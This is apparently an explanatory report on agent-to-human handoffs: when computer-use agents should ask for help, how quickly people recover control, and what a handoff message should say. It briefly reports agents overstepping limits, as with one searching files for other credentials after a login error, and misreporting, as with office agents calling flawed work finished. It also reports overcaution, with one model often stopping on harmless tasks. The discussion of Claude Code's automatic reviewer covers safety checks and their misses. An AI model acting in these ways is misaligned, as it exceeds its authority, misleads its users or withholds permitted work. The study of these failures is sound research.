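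Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps, so a rule that never asks is right about the other 214, an accuracy of 85.3%. The best tuned model, a version of Google's Gemma 27B trained on CowCorpus, had the same accuracy because it caught 8 of the interventions but also raised 8 false alarms. The paper claims an improvement in accuracy of 61.4 to 63.4%, but these figures are percentage-point differences from the untrained models. Untrained Gemma would have asked at almost nine in ten steps, which made it far less accurate than the rule.

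Accuracy is a poor measure when interventions are rare, so the researchers also devised a Perfect Timing Score. For each intervention, it is:

PTS = σ(hit − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)

Here hit is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of steps by which a false alarm came too early. The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The penalty for a false alarm is 0.2 if it comes one step early and 1.8 if it comes three steps early, which is more than the reward for a correct prediction.

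On this score, the tuned model got 0.303, a rule that always asks got 0.151, and a rule that never asks got 0. (The formula as printed would give the never-ask rule about 0.68, so the reported scores must include a further penalty for a missed intervention.) The tuned model therefore has some ability to judge timing, which its accuracy doesn't reflect. However, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model without this training, scored 0.293. When Claude reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.164.

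A more basic problem is that the model learns when people did intervene, which isn't always when they should have. If a participant missed a wrong date, the agent appears to have done well in that recording. A model trained on such recordings will learn to overlook wrong dates too.

Guo and colleagues built a smaller tuned model into a new version of CowPilot, called PlowPilot, which prompts the person only when it predicts an intervention. Only four of the original 20 participants accepted an invitation to return, so the researchers recruited 12 new people. On six questions about the experience, these 16 people's ratings were on average 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. Agreement that the agent saved time, for example, rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

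This is weak evidence that the timing improved. Twelve of the 16 participants had never used CowPilot, so the study mostly compares different people at different times, without random assignment. The researchers compared the newcomers' ratings with those of the four returning participants and concluded that they did not differ. But a comparison of 12 people with four can detect only large differences, and the reported p-values suggest that ratings on two of the six questions did differ at the usual 5% level.

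The choice of comparison matters even more, because CowPilot asks the user about every step and people might prefer any agent that interrupted them less. To show that the predictions helped, the study would have needed a third agent that stopped as rarely as PlowPilot but at random moments. The smaller model predicted only 22% of interventions in the offline test, so users may have liked PlowPilot mainly because it seldom interrupted them. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and an agent that seldom interrupts can please people while letting more mistakes through.

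### Asking only after trying everything else

Designers can also give the agent written instructions on when to ask. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that treats the user as one member of a team of agents. A coordinating model assigns each step to a web-browsing agent, a programming agent, a file-handling agent or the user, based on a short description of what each can do. Under the user's description, the coordinator may ask the user for clarification, or for help when it is stuck, but should do its best with the other agents first. The researchers arrived at this wording through informal trials because they had no data on the right time to interrupt someone.

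The instruction to try other means before asking for help works for a seat map that won't load, since the agent may well find another way to choose a seat, but it is a bad instruction for a login. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, describes an agent that ran into an authentication error and began searching through files for other credentials.

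Magentic-UI therefore has a separate check for consequential actions. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicks are labelled maybe, so a language model looks at each proposed click and decides whether the user must approve it. Nearly all of a computer-use agent's consequential actions fall into this middle category, including clicking the button that buys a ticket, so the check depends largely on the model's judgement.

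Mozannar and colleagues tested whether asking for help improved results on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web searches, files and code. A language model played the user. In the main test, the researchers gave it a human-written plan for solving each task and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. With this simulated user, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and about once in each of those.

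The agent's questions may not explain the whole gain, because the simulated user also helped in other ways. It commented on the agent's plan before work began, and it supplied an answer if the agent finished without one. That happened in 18% of tasks, or about 29, while the whole improvement was about 35 tasks. Some of the 29 answers may have been wrong, but the headline figures don't separate their effect from that of the agent's questions. The simulated user also gave away the answer in up to 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself. With a different simulated user, which ran on a stronger model but had no plan to consult, success rose to 42.6% and the agent asked in 4.3% of tasks.

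The agent's low rate of requests may be a weakness as well as a strength. It failed about 113 of the 162 tasks when working alone, but asked for help on about 16 when the informed user was available.

Tests with a simulated user can show whether good, immediate information helps the agent, but not how much a request burdens a person, because a simulated user is always available and never loses patience. This one also had no tools, so it could answer questions but could not take over the browser. Mozannar and colleagues argue that human help could be worth more than these results suggest, because a real user can intervene without being asked. But real users also reply late, misread questions and give wrong answers, so the true value could be lower.

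The researchers also interviewed 12 people after each had spent about an hour with the system. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out the price of aquarium passes. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four wanted to approve payments. Two preferred more approvals than necessary, to be sure that the agent made no important decision alone. Three complained that when they asked for a change of plan, the agent made them approve the changed plan.

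Participants welcomed questions more than requests for approval. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, such as what their budget was before it recommended a restaurant, and two wanted it to ask several questions in one interruption. Four wanted approval requests to offer a third option besides yes and no. For the traveller, that could be a button for the later flight. All 12 participants had some experience with agents, but none used this one for long, so the interviews are better evidence of what people want than of how they would behave after a month.

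*Are We There Yet?* (2026) found similar wishes among blind people using agents on desktop computers. Participants wanted the agent to check its assumptions and ask before important clicks. When they got stuck, they often wanted it to explain where they were on the screen and what their options were, without taking over the whole task. An agent built only to finish tasks would miss such requests.

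### Agents that don't know they need help

An agent can ask for help at the right moment only if it notices that something is wrong. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tests this by comparing two ways of involving a human expert in professional software tasks. In one, the expert watches the agent, takes over to correct serious errors, then hands control back. In the other, the expert acts only when the agent uses a special action to request help. The comparison covers only tasks in the code editor VSCode.

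| Agent's model | Task level | Success alone | Success when the expert can take over | Success when the agent can ask | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Harder | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Harder | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 0.2 |

Neither agent asked for anything on the basic tasks, although GPT-5 failed almost half of them and Qwen2.5-VL failed more than half. Judging by the percentages, there seem to be only about 15 harder tasks, so each of the small gains from asking may come from a single extra success.

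The takeover results partly reflect the expert's own work. On the harder tasks, the expert spent an average of 47.5 seconds per task operating the software for GPT-5 and 62.4 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL. Across all the applications in the benchmark, a person needs an average of 83 seconds to do a whole task at that level, so the expert did a substantial part of the work. These times also exclude the time the expert spent watching the agent, which a traveller who wants to put the phone away can't do.

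Training can make agents better at judging when to ask for help. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade a phone agent's actions from 1 to 5, then trained the agent to predict this grade along with each action. The agent requests help when the predicted grade falls below a threshold. By the paper's measure, more than 70% of these requests were justified. Instructing the original agent to ask, without this training, reduced its success on difficult tasks from 14% to 10%.

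Asking for help improved results much more when a person answered than when GPT-4o did. In a test of 50 instructions on real phones, the original agent completed 26%. OS-Kairos completed 32% when GPT-4o answered its requests and 70% when a person did. An agent can therefore ask at a good moment and still fail because the helper is no better at the step than the agent, as the takeover rule in the previous section predicts.

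OS-Kairos outputs a low score without identifying the problem. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to recognise four kinds of trouble and ask a specific question about each. The four kinds are an abnormal screen, a sensitive action, missing information, and several acceptable choices. In one test, models saw a screenshot and had to name the kind of trouble or say that all was normal. Existing models were right between 47% and 61% of the time, and the trained agent was right 80% of the time. The agent's largest version also chose the right next action in 73% of cases with missing information, where no untrained model exceeded 21%, but in only 48% of cases with several acceptable choices.

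The test uses single screenshots with prepared human answers, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would ask too often over a long task. Wu and colleagues also found that answers can distract an agent. When they added correct questions and answers to the prompts of untrained models, the score of one of the smaller models fell from 38% to 30% on ordinary screens, while the largest model's score fell by about one point. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn through reward, still lists deciding when to ask for help as something future agents could learn this way.

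All of these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old, and later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it requested missing credentials or access. Users interrupted mainly to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

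Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so the contrast with ProSoftArena's silent agents is plausible. But Claude itself categorised the reasons, nearly all the work was programming, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have asked at the right moments. Newer models in other settings still make both kinds of error. The office agents described earlier usually reported flawed work as finished, while Claude Opus 5 often stopped on harmless tasks. An agent that is good at recognising hazards described on the page may still be bad at recognising its own mistakes.

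### The two errors side by side

For each system, the table compares the share of necessary stops it missed with the share of other steps it interrupted. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

| System | Necessary stops missed | Other steps interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| CowCorpus test: never ask | 100% | 0% |
| CowCorpus test: always ask | 0% | 100% |
| CowCorpus test: tuned Gemma 27B | 78% | 4% |
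| CowCorpus test: Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 26% |
| CowCorpus test: Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 43% | 35% |
| Claude Code's automatic reviewer, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code's automatic reviewer, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The last two rows come from a different design. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and hands the decision to the user. The review has a quick first stage that blocks anything doubtful and a second stage that reconsiders those cases more carefully. The second stage nearly eliminates needless blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

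The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because they define a necessary stop differently. In the CowCorpus rows, it is any moment when a person intervened, even over a matter of taste. In the reviewer rows, it is an action that went dangerously beyond what the user had authorised, which should be easier to spot. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of such actions, so the 17% represents about nine misses.

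Suppose the traveller's booking takes 40 steps and the agent should stop at three of them: the login, the fare and the payment. At the rates in the table, the tuned Gemma model would miss two of the three and interrupt needlessly once or twice. Gemini would miss one and interrupt needlessly about 13 times. A traveller interrupted that often would probably give up on the agent, or be tapping "yes" without reading by the time the payment came up.

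In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent could make the same mistake by treating "book me a flight" as consent to pay €265.

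### When people approve without reading

The usual remedy for missed stops is to make the agent ask for approval more often, which assumes that people read what they approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve without reading, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which may mean that they read plans more carefully, or only that plans leave more room for disagreement.

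In a more informative experiment from the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

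The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been more careless than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. Neither fact easily explains why the refusal rate fell so far as the requests accumulated, which indicates that needless questions made people worse at answering the necessary one.

The approval calculation in the previous section assumed that the traveller catches half of the agent's errors. It gave an expected loss of $11, compared with $20 if the agent bought the ticket without asking. If the traveller is as inattentive as the average tester, the expected loss rises to about $18. After 50 requests, it reaches $20, and asking for approval no longer reduces the loss.

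Many users have stopped answering requests one at a time. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen not to see further requests for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks off. Experience seems to encourage this. In Anthropic's earlier study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of them, and the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Over the same period, interruptions rose from about 5% of Claude's turns to 9%.

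Anthropic attributes this to experienced users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be partly true, but these users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. A higher rate of interruptions also doesn't show that people catch the errors that matter. Watching and stepping in may suit programmers better than travellers. Programmers can often test code and restore an earlier version, but a traveller who steps in after the agent has paid may find that the fare isn't refundable.

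In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live software systems themselves. The traveller's payment is more like those changes than like a routine command. It comes up once, and the traveller can check the date and the price without technical knowledge. People may well read such a request more carefully than the testers read theirs, provided the agent hasn't already asked them about minor steps such as the cookie banner, the seat map and the newsletter.

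## How long people need to recover control

The traveller on the train knows how to buy a plane ticket, but after half an hour of doing something else, they need time to work out what the agent has done before they can safely finish the purchase. Recovery time is the time from the notice of a handoff until the person performs as well as someone who was in control throughout. It is awkward to measure because it requires a comparison with people who never gave up control. Many experiments instead measure the time until something easier to record, such as a driver first touching the brake, but a driver can brake before understanding what is happening on the road.

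### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next. A traveller who opens the browser and sees a payment page for €265 has perception. In this case, comprehension is realising that the fare was €180 when the agent chose the flight, and projection is knowing that the airline will release the seat in six minutes if nobody pays. The traveller can press the payment button with perception alone, but needs comprehension and projection to decide whether to press it.

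People who leave a task to a machine tend to lose track of what is happening, and they perform worse when they have to take the task back. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It can affect even people who stay and watch, because they see the results of decisions without having made them.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the problem is so hard to avoid. She was a psychologist at University College London, and she wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

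1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the rest, along with the duty to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires practised skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its current state.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without use. The picture takes time to build, because it consists of the operator's own predictions and decisions about the process, which nobody can simply read off a dial.
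4. Watching is a poor substitute for doing the job. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.
5. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job then needs more skill than usual.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do well. Bainbridge adds that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

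"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) is based mostly on earlier studies and events in control rooms, and reports no new experiment. One of its observations gives a rough idea of the times involved. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, even though they were skilled and did the job every day.

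The loss of skill matters less for a personal errand, because the traveller has bought plane tickets before and will probably manage the airline's website. It matters more for an accounts clerk whose agent has filed every expense claim for two years, or for a new clerk who has never filed one by hand. Not knowing the current state of the task affects all of them from the first handoff, however skilled they are.

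Two of Bainbridge's points about monitoring automation also apply to agents. If a computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A traveller whose agent has compared 40 fares is in this position. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she recommends that automation fail obviously. An agent that reloads a broken seat map for nine minutes without telling the traveller similarly hides the problem, and uses up most of the time the traveller would have had to fix it.

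### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have timed handoffs most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from a request to take over, or a road event that called for a takeover, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the means in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, repeats the average from Zhang and colleagues and does not provide an independent estimate.

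The range reflects the design of the experiments as much as the drivers. The mean of almost 20 seconds comes from a study in which a countdown gave drivers a minute to take over. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much time people believe they have, so a designer cannot treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed human limit.

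Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of what causes a delay.

| Difference between the two conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the danger | +1.35 seconds |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert and unoccupied | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
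| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Request with sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The researchers found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

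The overall average probably makes drivers look faster than they are. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. A fast response can also be a bad one. In several of the studies, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Similarly, a traveller who taps "yes" to €265 within a second of the message arriving has responded quickly, but probably without considering the price.

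Most of these experiments put drivers under pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, instead asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took longer than those in earlier, urgent experiments. They were slower still, and their times varied more, when they had a second task, such as reading a newspaper. This is closer to the usual situation of someone using an agent, who is busy with something else and isn't expecting a handoff.

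Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used real cars. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) tested whether simulators give realistic times by comparing 26 people in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a computer-generated voice asked the drivers to resume control or announced that the automation was available. Before the drive, the researchers had told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

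| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Shortest time | 1.97 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Longest time | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |

The motorway drivers were faster than the simulator drivers, possibly because a mistake at 70 miles an hour is more alarming in a real car. But they had also received extra training, and they switched modes with a lever beside the steering wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference came from driving on a real road.

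Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times and conclude that simulators are a valid research tool. However, they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and almost any two sorted lists correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, not that a driver who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the motorway.

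Liang and colleagues calculated an even shorter average, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers. The type of driver matters here too. Google's own figure of 0.84 seconds, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, came from professional test drivers, whose job was to be ready to take over. A traveller reading on a train is unlikely to respond as quickly.

In both of Eriksson and colleagues' groups, the slowest takeover took at least five times as long as the median one. Eriksson and colleagues recommend designing for the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the average. A time budget set at the 95th percentile is better than one set at the average, but it is still too short for one takeover in 20. That may be acceptable for a login page, where the traveller can try again, but it is a high failure rate for a payment that goes through unless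 somebody objects.

### How long drivers need to drive well again

A driver who has touched the wheel may still be driving badly. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers in a motion simulator for a minute after the automation switched off, and analysed results from 37 of them. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

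On both drives, people made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds, which the researchers interpret as a delay before people actually resumed control. Corrections then rose sharply, and the car's position in the lane varied much more. Steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds, more than ten times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

Drivers kept their eyes more steadily on the road when the automation handed back control at regular intervals. When it switched off because they had looked away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability, but drivers in the second case were already inattentive when they got control back, so inattention could explain the result just as well.

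The study also had no baseline of continuous manual driving. Drivers' steering stabilized after 40 seconds, but it may still have been worse than if they had been driving all along. By the strict definition of recovery time, the estimate of 35 to 40 seconds could therefore be too low.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 real-road recordings of ordinary drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. The drivers usually chose when to take over, without being asked to.

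Wang and Zhou judged the danger by time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The median time until the danger had passed was 2.1 seconds, but in about a quarter of cases it had not passed after five seconds.

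Part of this delay is physical, since a car takes time to slow down even when the driver brakes at once, and the car ahead may be braking too. People also tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking, so it is unsurprising that it shrinks somewhat further. Even so, conditions for a handoff were favourable, because the drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and in almost two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the system switched off. If the situation often gets worse before it improves even for these drivers, someone who has been away from the task will probably have at least as much trouble.

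### Returning to interrupted work

Research on interruptions is closer to office work, because participants do tasks that require them to remember a plan. After an interruption, people need a moment to collect their thoughts before their next action, a delay psychologists call the resumption lag. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton found that people doing a complex task took 3.8 seconds to make their first move after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted moves.

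In three experiments, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions (*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*). They argue that the memory of a goal decays unless the person can rehearse it, and that a demanding interruption prevents rehearsal. The interruptions lasted a minute at most, so the experiments don't show how the delay grows when someone is away for an afternoon. It may level off once the person has forgotten the plan entirely and has to reconstruct it from the screen.

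What people see before and after an interruption also affects how easily they resume a task. In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people during Tower of London problems, in which the solver rearranges objects on pegs to match a target pattern. People resumed faster if they had a brief chance to prepare before the interruption, because they could link their next move to something visible. They found it harder to resume when the experimenters changed those cues during the interruption.

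An agent routinely changes the on-screen cues a person would use to resume a task. For example, a traveller who last saw a list of flights comes back to a payment form, so nothing on the screen matches what they remember. An agent that needs help also tends to stop without warning, so the person has no chance to prepare.

Besides slowing people down, an interruption can make them lose their place in a task with a fixed order of steps and repeat or skip a step. They are especially prone to forget steps that come after they have achieved the main goal, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. The traveller who takes over at the payment page might pay and close the browser without noticing that the airline still needs a passport number before issuing a boarding pass.

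The participants in these experiments had done the first half of the task themselves, so they were recalling a plan they had once known. The traveller taking over from an agent has to learn for the first time which fares it rejected and what it typed on the passenger form. A resumption lag of a few seconds is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how long the traveller will need.

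### The time-budget condition

A handoff can prevent harm only if the person notices it, understands the situation and acts before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time budget

The time budget runs from the handoff notice until it is too late to act. If the person steps in without being asked, it starts at the first visible sign of trouble. Each component of the time needed to recover control varies between people and between occasions, so a designer needs to know how often the total exceeds the budget. The average total doesn't show this.

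Suppose the traveller is watching an agent that acts every five seconds. It selects the wrong date, and its next three actions are to confirm the passengers, accept the conditions and pay. The traveller has 15 seconds to stop it before it pays. If they take three seconds to notice the date, five to be sure that it is wrong and one to press the stop button, they stop the agent with six seconds to spare. If the date appears only on the last page before the payment, they have five seconds but need nine, so the agent buys the ticket.

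Someone who isn't watching the agent is much further from stopping it in time. The agent completes roughly one action for every five seconds the person takes to stop it.

| Time until the person stops the agent | Further actions by the agent |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 |
| 9 seconds | 1 |
| 40 seconds | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 60 |
| 1 hour | 720 |

The average answering times in the Electric Elves project were five minutes and one hour. Sixty actions are more than enough to complete the 40-step booking.

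The watching traveller can improve the odds by stopping the agent first and working out the problem afterwards. This removes the five seconds needed to be sure and cuts the total from nine seconds to four, just inside the five-second budget. Bainbridge suggests something similar for industrial plants, where an operator can gain time with a response practised until it requires no thought. Stopping first works only if needless stops do little harm and the person watches closely the whole time, which by Bainbridge's account nobody can do for much longer than half an hour.

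Bainbridge also recommends different responses for different speeds of failure. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator has time to diagnose the problem and shut it down manually. If a failure does its damage within a few seconds, the response must be automatic, and where that is impossible and the damage would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A fast agent with access to a payment page can do damage within seconds, so a person with a stop button will often be too late. This is another reason for the software to enforce a stop before the payment.

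Once the agent has paused, it does nothing further, so the time available depends on the outside world. Here, the airline holds the seat for fifteen minutes. If the traveller needs two minutes to understand the page and two to pay, they must notice the message within eleven minutes. The chance that they do depends on how quickly they usually answer and how long the agent waited before asking. The figures below assume, as in the earlier calculation for the Electric Elves, that answers arrive at a constant rate.

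| When the agent asks | Time left to notice the message | Chance of success if answers take 5 minutes on average | Chance if they take an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the hold begins | 11 minutes | 89% | 17% |
| After nine minutes of retrying the seat map | 2 minutes | 33% | 3% |

Even the traveller who answers quickly, and would otherwise probably succeed, will probably fail if the agent first spends nine minutes trying on its own. This is a drawback of telling an agent to try everything else before it asks for help. The traveller can't make up the nine minutes by working faster, because understanding and paying take only four of the fifteen minutes.

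Better still, the agent could ask how much the traveller is willing to pay and which seat they would like before the airline's timed hold begins, which happens after the login. The only risk of a slow answer would then be that the fare changes.

Driving researchers have a formula for setting the time budget when the designer can control it. In Liang and colleagues' version, the budget is the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Using recommendations from several experiments, they found that takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, so the driver's first response took up less than a third of the recommended budget. The studies recommended total budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds.

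Those budgets are much shorter than the time steering took to settle in Merat and colleagues' simulator. The two results are compatible, because a driver can avoid an obstacle while still steering unevenly. How fully a person needs to recover depends on what they have to do next. The traveller needs to know very little about the booking to type a password and rather more to choose a seat, but needs a good understanding of the whole booking to decide whether to pay.

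More time does not always help. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes excessive, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They describe this pattern qualitatively and do not say exactly where the decline begins. A traveller who gets a message an hour before a payment might also dismiss it and forget, though they could find the message again later.

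### Whether driving results carry over

The biggest difference from driving is that a computer task can pause during the handoff. A car on a motorway keeps moving, so the driver has to recover control while the danger approaches. When an agent pauses before an action, the page usually stays as it is, and the traveller can safely spend two minutes reading it. For such handoffs, it doesn't matter whether a person responds in two seconds or four.

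Even while the agent is paused, the airline's hold can run out, a website can log the user out for inactivity, prices can change, and other people can keep editing a shared document. An email leaves as soon as the agent clicks "Send", and after that there may be nothing for the person to take over. For an irreversible action like this, the whole time budget has to come before the click.

Computer work can also require more understanding than driving does. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen. On a payment page, the traveller may see the price but not the passenger's name, which the agent entered three pages earlier. The traveller may not discover that the name is misspelt until they reach the airport, whereas a driver who misjudges a bend soon finds out. Someone can therefore feel fully back in control, and act quickly and smoothly, while still missing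 an important fact.

The exact times in the driving research are the findings least likely to carry over to computer use. The 35 to 40 seconds of unsteady steering partly reflect the physical difficulty of controlling a car, which filling in a form doesn't involve. Holding a phone also slows a driver, who must put it down to grasp the wheel, but the traveller receives the message on their phone and may take over on it too.

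Some of the broader findings are more likely to hold. A first response comes before full recovery, a few people take far longer than the rest, and people who are busy with something else respond more slowly. None of these depends on steering a vehicle, and the interruption experiments independently support the effect of a demanding second task. Expecting a handoff probably helps here too, which is a reason to tell the traveller at the start that the booking will need a login and a payment. Messages and displays might help the traveller understand the page faster, but only after the traveller has seen the message.

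The largest gap in the driving evidence is that the drivers were always in the seat, even when they were reading or had their eyes closed. An agent's user may be in a meeting, on a flight or asleep, and may come back after several hours. Noticing the handoff then takes longer than the rest of the recovery, and the user may have forgotten why they started the task. The interruption experiments don't fill this gap either, because they were limited to about a minute.

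The studies of computer-use agents in the previous section don't measure how long an unprepared person would need to catch up. *ProSoftArena* timed the expert's work after a takeover, but that expert knew the software and had been watching the agent. Without this measurement, the error rates assumed in the takeover rule for prepared and unprepared travellers are still only illustrations.

An experiment could measure this fairly directly. Some participants would book a flight by hand. Others would take over the same booking from an agent at the payment page, after watching it throughout or after five minutes, an hour or a day away. In some bookings, the agent would have entered a wrong date or name on an earlier page. The researchers would record when each person first acted, when they made their first correct decision, and whether they found the error before paying. Measuring only the time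 to the first click would repeat the main weakness of the driving studies, because the person who clicks "Pay" soonest may not have checked the date.

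## What the agent should tell the person at the handoff

Suppose the airline's seat map has failed to load, and the agent messages the traveller for help. The traveller needs to know seven things before they can safely do anything in the browser.

| What the person needs to know | In the flight example |
|---|---|
| The goal | A flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen that lands before noon tomorrow |
| What the agent has done | Picked the 07:10 flight and entered the passenger's details |
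| What has already taken effect outside the screen | The airline is holding the fare, and nobody has paid |
| What is still pending | The seat and the payment |
| Why the agent stopped | The seat map failed to load twice |
| What the person should do | Choose a seat |
| By when | 18:42, when the hold ends |

Repeating the goal the traveller set lets them notice if the agent has misunderstood it. Effects outside the screen are the easiest item to leave out because the open page usually doesn't show them. For example, the seat map won't show that the agent has already emailed the hotel about a late arrival.

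*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them. Clearing a draft form is reversible. A mistaken email to the hotel is compensatable, because the agent can send a correction, although the hotel may already have given the room away. A completed payment is irreversible. A traveller who knows that everything the agent has done so far is reversible can take over with much less checking.

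### History and present state

The agent should report both the history (what it did) and the state (how things stand now). Suppose the traveller approves the payment, the agent clicks "Pay", and the page freezes and then reloads with an empty payment form. The history is "clicked Pay at 18:36", and the state is "payment form open, card details blank". A traveller who sees only the history may assume they have a ticket and close the browser, while one who sees only the state may pay twice. A traveller who sees both will know to check the airline's list of bookings before doing anything else.

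*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the current state from the history in a design for agents that work while their users do something else. Each task is represented as a goal, a set of constraints, the observed state, the actions now available, and the history. A returning user should be able to understand the state and act on it without reading the history, but can open the history if something looks odd. If the agent can't establish the current state, the interface should show that the state is uncertain. After the frozen payment, "payment status unknown" would be the most useful thing on the traveller's screen.

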